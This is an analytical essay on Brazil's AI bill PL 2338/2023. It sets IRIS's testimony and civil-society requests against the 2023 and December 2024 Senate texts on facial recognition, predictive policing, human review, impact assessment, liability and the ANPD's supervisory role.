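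She also thought the bill neglected AI's benefits, especially in government. She wanted the Senate to remove the justice system from the high-risk list so that overloaded courts could use AI to classify cases and suggest drafts. To those who feared that AI would send people to prison, she replied that it could also help get them released on the right day. The fear and her reply can both be right, because tracking when a prison sentence ends is a different use of AI from picking a suspect out of a crowd. Neither of the bans Rodrigues argued for would prevent AI from being used to track release dates.

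In her closing statement, made before Bliacheriene spoke, Rodrigues asked senators to complement predictions about AI with a realistic look at harm that had already occurred. This is a reasonable starting point for risk analysis, but it falls short of the method Bliacheriene described. Rodrigues had said, without giving figures for either, that the harm from facial recognition far outweighed its benefits. The impact assessments she requested could provide such evidence for individual systems, but she wanted the bans without waiting for it.

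Carlos Affonso de Souza, speaking for the internet companies' association Abranet, objected that the bill's definitions recognised only suppliers and operators of AI, which did not clearly cover a company that builds a general-purpose model for others to customise. Rodrigues did not address this, although IRIS had asked in 2022 for definitions of the different people in the supply chain.

### Did Brazil need a new law yet?

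Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the national council that oversees public prosecutors, doubted that a long new statute would bring legal certainty. He said the Constitution already contained the relevant principles, including human dignity, privacy and economic freedom, and asked whether interpreting them well might be better than passing a new law. Since he saw law as usually developing after harm and litigation, he also asked whether Congress should wait and widen the debate. He presented these ideas as questions. He also praised Rodrigues for raising the racial issues that distinguish Brazil from Europe.

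Her remarks answer Badaró fairly directly. She had already argued that principles were insufficient and that existing anti-discrimination law did not make an AI rule redundant. In her closing statement, she agreed that the technology's future was uncertain but said this did not justify ignoring what people could already see. If harm is already occurring, a policy of waiting for harm gives no reason to delay further. Badaró could still reply that courts should deal with present harm under existing law, but a person who does not know how a system reached its decision may be unable to bring a case.

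Senator Izalci Lucas thought regulation was premature. He said Brazil liked to regulate everything and was regulating AI before anyone knew what it would become. He added that countries more advanced in the field still had very little regulation, and that a mistaken law could seriously damage innovation. He ended more moderately, saying Congress should neither regulate too much nor leave AI uncontrolled.

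Rodrigues replied that a law could be firm on rights and responsibilities and flexible enough to keep up with the technology, but she did not say how. The coalition's note had suggested one way to do this, letting the supervisory authority add uses to the list of bans, but that would only make the law stricter. Aranha answered the comparison with other countries. She said that even in the United States, which she considered more liberal on regulation, the medical regulator, the FDA, asks makers of AI devices where their data came from, whether the data are representative and how they reduce bias.

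The dispute over timing resembles the main division that Gomes found across the hearings. Gomes analyzed the transcripts of 14 CTIA meetings, including this one, with the program IRaMuTeQ, which split them into segments of about 40 words and grouped those with similar vocabulary. Language about governance and risk made up 33.1% of the material, and language about innovation and Brazil's place in the world made up 35.5%. Meetings with more of one tended to have less of the other, with a correlation of −0.743. Gomes interpreted this as a structural conflict between protecting rights and promoting innovation.

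That is weak evidence against Rodrigues's claim that the two are compatible. The groups are shares of a fixed total, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. The method also measures what people talked about, and a speaker can mention innovation to defend regulation, as Rodrigues did.

Gomes's count of speakers is more informative. She classed only five of the 104 people who addressed the meetings as representing groups outside the technical, political and business elite, and only one of those five as representing Black activists. She listed Rodrigues under associations and sectoral organisations. The count therefore shows how few speakers represented the people most exposed to harm, but not how often other speakers raised those people's concerns.

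### Who should supervise AI?

Rodrigues used most of her closing time to call for multistakeholder and interdisciplinary governance. She said that technical experts should take a leading part because they understand how AI works, but that lawyers, social scientists and anthropologists should join them because the technology affects society. She did not propose a particular institution or say whether these groups should make decisions or only advise.

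Senator Marcos Pontes, who was chairing, thought a single agency could not understand every sector that uses AI and would interfere with existing regulators. He preferred a council of those regulators, perhaps based in an existing body such as the GSI, the presidency's institutional security office. Each regulator would keep responsibility for AI in its own field. Pontes's outline gave no seats to civil society, researchers or companies, so the council would not have been multistakeholder in Rodrigues's sense.

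Cynthia Picolo, LAPIN's director and a co-author of the coalition's note, agreed that sector regulators knew their fields best and should keep their powers. But she argued that they needed a central body to coordinate them, set priorities and commission studies. Without one, oversight would become fragmented, a problem already identified in Brazil by an assessment then under way using UNESCO's method. For example, hospitals, banks and telephone companies may all use the same hiring software, but recruitment isn't the main concern of any of their sector regulators.

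Rodrigues said she shared Picolo's belief in multistakeholder governance, but she did not expressly endorse a central body. The coalition's note went much further than either of them at the hearing. Azevedo and colleagues wanted an authority with its own budget, secure terms for its directors and the power to audit systems even when they contained trade secrets, which it would have to protect. They would let accredited universities, research centres and civil society groups take part in the audits. They were willing to make the data protection authority, the ANPD, responsible for AI if it received more powers, money and specialist staff.

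## How does the bill compare with what IRIS asked for?

The bill as introduced in 2023 came close to IRIS's requests on human review and impact assessment. The Senate weakened both provisions in December 2024, but it added bans on autonomous weapons and some predictive policing. Neither version contains the full ban on facial recognition in public spaces that IRIS wanted, and the Senate's gives police more room to use it to find people with outstanding arrest warrants.

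### What IRIS wrote after the hearing

IRIS published a short report on AI regulation, *Contribuições para a regulação de IA no Brasil* (Silva and Silva, 2023), in December 2023, two months after the hearing. Silva and Silva based it on a panel they had organised at the Brazilian Internet Forum, held in Uberlândia from 30 May to 2 June. One of them, Fernanda Rodrigues, had testified for IRIS. The four panellists came from the research institute IP.rec, the Federal University of Pará, the software consultancy ThoughtWorks and the foreign ministry.

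The report does not attribute any point to a named panellist. Silva and Silva call its recommendations the organisers' own reading of the discussion, which the panellists may not share. The report is therefore better evidence of IRIS's views than of the panel's.

Much of it repeats Rodrigues's testimony, including the claims that regulation need not block innovation and that several disciplines and sectors should shape the rules. Silva and Silva also ask lawmakers to consider Brazil's lack of infrastructure for developing its own AI, and to learn from countries beyond the United States and Europe. The second request is a change of emphasis, since IRIS judged PL 21/2020 against the European proposal throughout its 2022 submission. They also want regular public scrutiny of AI systems, both online and in person, which could include transparency reports, impact assessments and audits.

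The report mentions a replacement text that Senator Marcos Pontes had recently put forward, but does not assess its articles. It takes no position on risk classes, facial recognition or the choice of supervisory authority. It predates the Senate vote by a year, so it does not give IRIS's view of the text that passed. IRIS's requests from 2022 and October 2023 are a better basis for comparison.

### The two texts side by side

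Senator Eduardo Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December 2024 contains a nearly final text of the bill. According to the Senado Federal, the committee then accepted one more amendment, on online content, and the full Senate adjusted the wording of article 44. The articles on rights and impact assessment should therefore be almost identical in the text that passed.

| What IRIS asked for | Bill as introduced, May 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
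|---|---|---|
| Ban on facial recognition in public spaces | Partly met: police need a specific federal law and a judge's order (art. 15) | Partly met: bans real-time use, with four exceptions (art. 13) |
| Ban on predictive policing | Not met: high risk (art. 17) | Partly met: bans scoring people's risk of offending, but allows some profiling as high risk (arts. 13, 14) |
| Bans on autonomous weapons and emotion recognition | Not met | Partly met: bans the weapons outside national defence; emotion recognition is high risk (arts. 1, 13, 14) |
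| Risk classes suited to Brazil | Partly met: 14 high-risk uses, which an authority can extend (arts. 17, 18) | Partly met: 12 high-risk uses, which regulators can extend (arts. 14–16) |
| Mandatory impact assessment, before and after launch | Met for high-risk systems (arts. 22–26) | Partly met: still mandatory for high-risk systems, but checking the risk class is optional (arts. 12, 25) |
| Human review without the "solely" condition | Met (arts. 9–11) | Partly met: high-risk systems only (art. 6) |
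| Strict liability for organisations | Partly met: high-risk and forbidden systems only (art. 27) | Not assessed |
| Duty to avoid discrimination and an anti-racism principle | Partly met: the duty but not the principle (arts. 3, 12) | Partly met: weaker duty, no such principle (arts. 3–5) |
| Multistakeholder supervision | Partly met: public consultation on new rules (art. 35) | Partly met: consultation and a council of experts (art. 16 and the governance chapter) |

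A provision that matches an IRIS request did not necessarily come from IRIS. Many others also wrote to the commission of jurists, and IRIS took several of its ideas from the European proposal that the jurists were also studying. Rodrigues's October 2023 requests came five months after Pacheco introduced the bill, so they cannot have influenced its first text.

### Bans beyond facial recognition

The 2023 text banned three practices outright: subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities. These bans closely resembled the European examples IRIS had cited in 2022.

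The Senate added a ban on systems meant to assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing a crime or reoffending. This would cover a score like the one COMPAS produces. But article 14 still permits administrative authorities to use individual profiles to predict offences, because it classes this use as high-risk. CGI.br, the multistakeholder committee that helps steer internet policy in Brazil, pointed out this contradiction in a 2026 technical note and asked deputies to delete the permission.

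The new ban also covers people and groups but not places, so software that uses old crime reports to select streets for police to patrol might remain lawful. The coalition's 2023 objection about biased police data would still apply to such software.

This ban is also limited to systems with the forbidden *purpose*. In a 2025 paper on risk classes, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that intent is hard to prove and asked deputies to remove the condition. CGI.br preferred to keep the condition but allow authorities to ban a system whose developer repeatedly fails to prevent forbidden uses.

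The Senate's position on autonomous weapons changed during 2024. In joint proposals that May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups called the preliminary draft's provisions surprisingly permissive. The December text bans the weapons, but article 1 exempts AI developed and used only for national defence. So the ban could stop a police force from using an armed drone that selects its own targets, but it would probably not stop the army.

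The bill keeps emotion recognition legal as a high-risk use. The coalition's 2025 wording would ban it in public and semi-open places, except for supervised therapy with informed consent.

### A police camera in a public square

Suppose city police install cameras in a busy square. Software compares every passing face with photographs of wanted people and alerts an officer when it finds a match.

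Under article 15 of the 2023 text, the force could not use the system until Congress had passed a specific federal law. A judge would also have to authorise its use in connection with an individual criminal case, and the purpose would have to be prosecuting a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, finding victims or missing people, or dealing with a crime in progress.

Article 13 of the Senate text looks stricter because it starts with a ban. It also covers private users, such as a shopping centre, whereas article 15 of the original dealt only with public security. But its exceptions do not depend on a further federal law, and one of them covers arrest warrants. The result depends on what the police are doing:

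| Purpose of the live search | Bill as introduced | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Find anyone with an outstanding arrest warrant | Forbidden, because the search is not tied to an individual case | Allowed |
| Gather evidence against one suspect | Allowed for crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, with the federal law and a judge's order | Allowed with a judge's order, if the offence is not minor and no other evidence is available |
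| Find a missing child | Allowed with the federal law and a judge's order | Allowed without a prior order |
| Catch someone committing a crime | Allowed with the federal law and a judge's order | Allowed if the crime carries more than two years in prison; police must inform a judge immediately |
| Identify everyone at a protest, with no suspect | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The ban Rodrigues proposed would forbid all five, including the search for a missing child, because she named no exceptions. The two texts differ most in the first row. Under the Senate text, a force with a list of outstanding warrants could scan the square every day if it showed that the scanning was proportionate and strictly necessary.

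CGI.br argues that the exceptions cannot be narrow in practice, because cameras must scan everybody to spot one wanted person and must already be running to catch a crime in progress. The argument is most convincing for crimes in progress. It is less convincing when a judge authorises a search for one suspect, because police could turn on the matching software only for the length of that search. They would still scan every passer-by while it was on.

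The committee also cites Buenos Aires, where the authorities introduced facial recognition to find about 40,000 fugitives but used it to obtain personal information on around 10 million people. For Brazil, CGI.br cites the monitoring project O Panóptico, which counted 495 active facial recognition projects in public security in December 2025. These projects potentially exposed 87 million people, about two-fifths of the population, to surveillance. That figure does not show how many people the cameras scanned or how often they led to an arrest.

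Both CGI.br and the coalition complain that the text does not say which risk class the permitted police uses belong to. The coalition calls this a "normative limbo". That may be slightly exaggerated, because article 23 in Gomes's draft requires an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric identification, and article 13 requires an official to review the software's inference. But the original bill was clearer, since it listed all biometric identification systems as high-risk, which made them subject to the full set of duties.

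The coalition wants to remove all four exceptions, in line with the national campaign that Rodrigues endorsed at the hearing. However, the coalition's wording limits the ban to public security, so it would drop the Senate's ban on private use. Like the Senate text, it covers only real-time identification, so police could still run recorded footage from the square through the same software the next day. The coalition had sought to forbid this in its 2023 note.

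CGI.br would also delete the four exceptions, but its draft lets a regulator create new ones for public security, criminal prosecution and missing people. Each new exception would need public consultation, a prior risk assessment and specific legislation. This approach is closer to the 2023 text than to IRIS's ban.

Congress is also considering a separate bill on facial recognition. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023) describes general rules for the technology's use by public bodies and operators of essential public services. The bill's official summary does not mention a ban. The Chamber has passed the bill to the Senate, where it was awaiting referral on 1 September 2026.

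### Human review and the high-risk list

The 2023 text gave people a right to human review of any AI decision, prediction or recommendation that had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests, even if the decision was not solely automated. In the earlier housing office example, the official's click would not have defeated an applicant's claim, because the right also covered recommendations.

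The office could avoid human review only by proving it was impossible, and would then have to reconsider the decision in another effective way. According to Senado Federal's copy of the original bill, people overseeing high-risk systems also had to be able to interpret, override and stop them. IRIS had asked for almost exactly these powers in 2022.

The Senate kept the right to human review for decisions that are not "solely" automated, but limited it to high-risk systems. The housing applicant would probably keep her right, because article 14 lists decisions on eligibility for essential public services as high-risk. The office might argue that its software performs only a "restricted procedural task", which the article excludes. That argument should fail if the software recommends refusals, but the applicant might have to contest it before getting her review.

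Credit scoring was on the high-risk list in 2023, but the Senate removed it. A person refused a loan would have no right to human review under the AI law unless the authorities treat credit as an essential service or put credit scoring back on the list. CGI.br and the coalition want credit scoring restored to the list. CGI.br notes that credit bureaus score the whole population and that the scores can affect mortgages, insurance and hiring.

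The Senate also made narrower changes to the list, excluding AI that helps courts with administrative work and health software that poses no relevant risk to patients. These exclusions partly address the complaint at the 2023 hearing that the bill treated whole sectors as dangerous. Regulators can still add uses to the list. Gomes defended an open list, arguing that a fixed one would favour companies whose risky products nobody had thought to include.

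Rodrigues wanted the classes to reflect Brazilian conditions, especially harm to Black people. Both texts let regulators consider discrimination and effects on vulnerable groups when they add a use, but neither set of criteria mentions race.

### Impact assessment

The 2023 text required every supplier to make a preliminary assessment of its system's risk before selling it or putting it into service. High-risk systems also needed an algorithmic impact assessment. Specialists with functional independence had to carry it out, examine possible discrimination and update the assessment throughout the system's life. These updates fit Rodrigues's request for checks that continue after launch.

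The original bill also settled three points that IRIS had left open in 2022. Companies would send the assessments to the supervisory authority, and the assessments' conclusions would be public, except for trade secrets. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement, or made to suspend the system.

The Senate kept the mandatory assessment for high-risk systems but made the preliminary assessment optional for most systems. The preliminary assessment remains compulsory only for generative AI, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' summary for deputies, *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. For other systems, it counts as good practice and can earn a company more favourable treatment. Gomes said the changes respected and encouraged economic freedom.

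CGI.br finds this contradictory, since a company's duties depend on its system's risk class, which the company doesn't have to determine. For example, a firm that sells software for filtering job applicants would still have to do an impact assessment, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. But if the firm never checks the list, both it and the regulator might miss this duty until an applicant complains. Regulators can ask for a preliminary assessment, but only if they know the system exists.

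The coalition and CGI.br both want to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again. CGI.br suggests a simple comparison with the legal lists and an easier procedure for small firms. The coalition would let regulators exempt some small firms. Either would reduce the burden on small businesses, which IRIS overlooked in 2022.

### Discrimination and liability

The 2023 text contained the duty to avoid discrimination that IRIS had requested. Article 12 prohibited systems that could cause direct or indirect discrimination and named race, colour and ethnicity among the protected characteristics. The list of principles included non-discrimination but not anti-racism.

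The Senate narrowed the duty to "unlawful or abusive" discrimination and removed the list of characteristics from the definition. The change could matter in court. Suppose a hiring program favours applicants from certain postcodes and so rejects more Black candidates. Under the original definition, this is indirect discrimination unless the criterion has a reasonable and legitimate justification, which puts pressure on the employer to provide one. Under the Senate's, it is indirect discrimination only if the criterion is abusive or unlawful, which seems to leave the applicant to show that it is. CGI.br nevertheless welcomes the Senate text's express mention of indirect discrimination, which matters for AI because a system can disadvantage a group without using race as an input.

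The 2023 text partly matched IRIS's position on liability. Suppliers and operators would be strictly liable for harm caused by high-risk or forbidden systems. For other systems, the law would presume they were at fault unless they proved otherwise. The text also included defences that IRIS had never listed. Suppliers and operators could escape liability by showing that they had not supplied, used or profited from the system, or that the harm was caused solely by the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event.

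The rejected job applicant would not have to prove negligence, because recruitment is high-risk. But suppliers and operators would be strictly liable only "to the extent of their participation" in the harm. Unless a court treated them as jointly liable, she might have to establish how much of the damage came from the employer and how much from the software supplier. IRIS had wanted the companies to divide the cost between themselves after paying her. The text also did not clearly cover a company that only sold the training data.

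### Who would supervise AI?

The 2023 text let the federal executive choose the supervisory authority, which would write rules, inspect companies, impose penalties and coordinate with sector regulators. The definition did not require the authority to be independent, so the government could have chosen a department within a ministry.

A draft that Gomes presented in April 2024 still left open which body would coordinate the system. In its comments on that draft, the data protection authority (ANPD, 2024) argued that it was the most suitable body to lead the system. By December the Senate text had made ANPD the coordinator, as reported in Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*. The text also requires the coordinator to have technical and decision-making autonomy.

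The ANPD would share AI regulation with sector regulators. Sector regulators would decide which uses in their fields are high-risk and receive the impact assessments, while the ANPD would issue general guidance and publish the combined list of high-risk uses. The ANPD would regulate directly only where an economic activity has no regulator, a role that Brasil de Fato described as residual. For example, the central bank would regulate AI in banking, while the ANPD would probably regulate AI in a clothing shop.

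This combines the two models that speakers debated at the 2023 hearing. It is less clear whether it provides the multistakeholder governance Rodrigues called for. The Senate text creates a council for cooperation among regulators and another for experts, and the executive would choose the members of both. Gomes rejected a senator's proposal to add three representatives of business confederations to the system because it was meant to coordinate public bodies, not to represent different sectors. That reasoning would also exclude civil society. CGI.br, which already brings these groups together, has offered to join the regulators' council.

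The government's separate bill, PL 6237/2025, would add a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence as the highest body for making, coordinating and supervising AI policy (Presidência da República, 2026). The council's members would be the heads of the ANPD and up to five ministries. The ANPD would still issue general rules and regulate areas without a regulator, but ministers would outnumber it on the council if the government filled all five places. The council itself would have no seats for researchers, companies or civil society.

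CGI.br explains that the government introduced its own bill to fix a possible constitutional defect. In Brazil, only the president can propose certain laws on the organisation of the federal administration, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. A company could challenge the ANPD's power to punish it if no valid law grants that power.

The separate bill also extends the ANPD's residual role from economic activities to "economic and social" ones. This could matter for the cameras in the square, because policing is not an economic activity. Under the Senate text, it is unclear whether the ANPD could act if the government named no regulator for policing. The broader wording might let it, although the police could dispute whether their work counts as a social activity.
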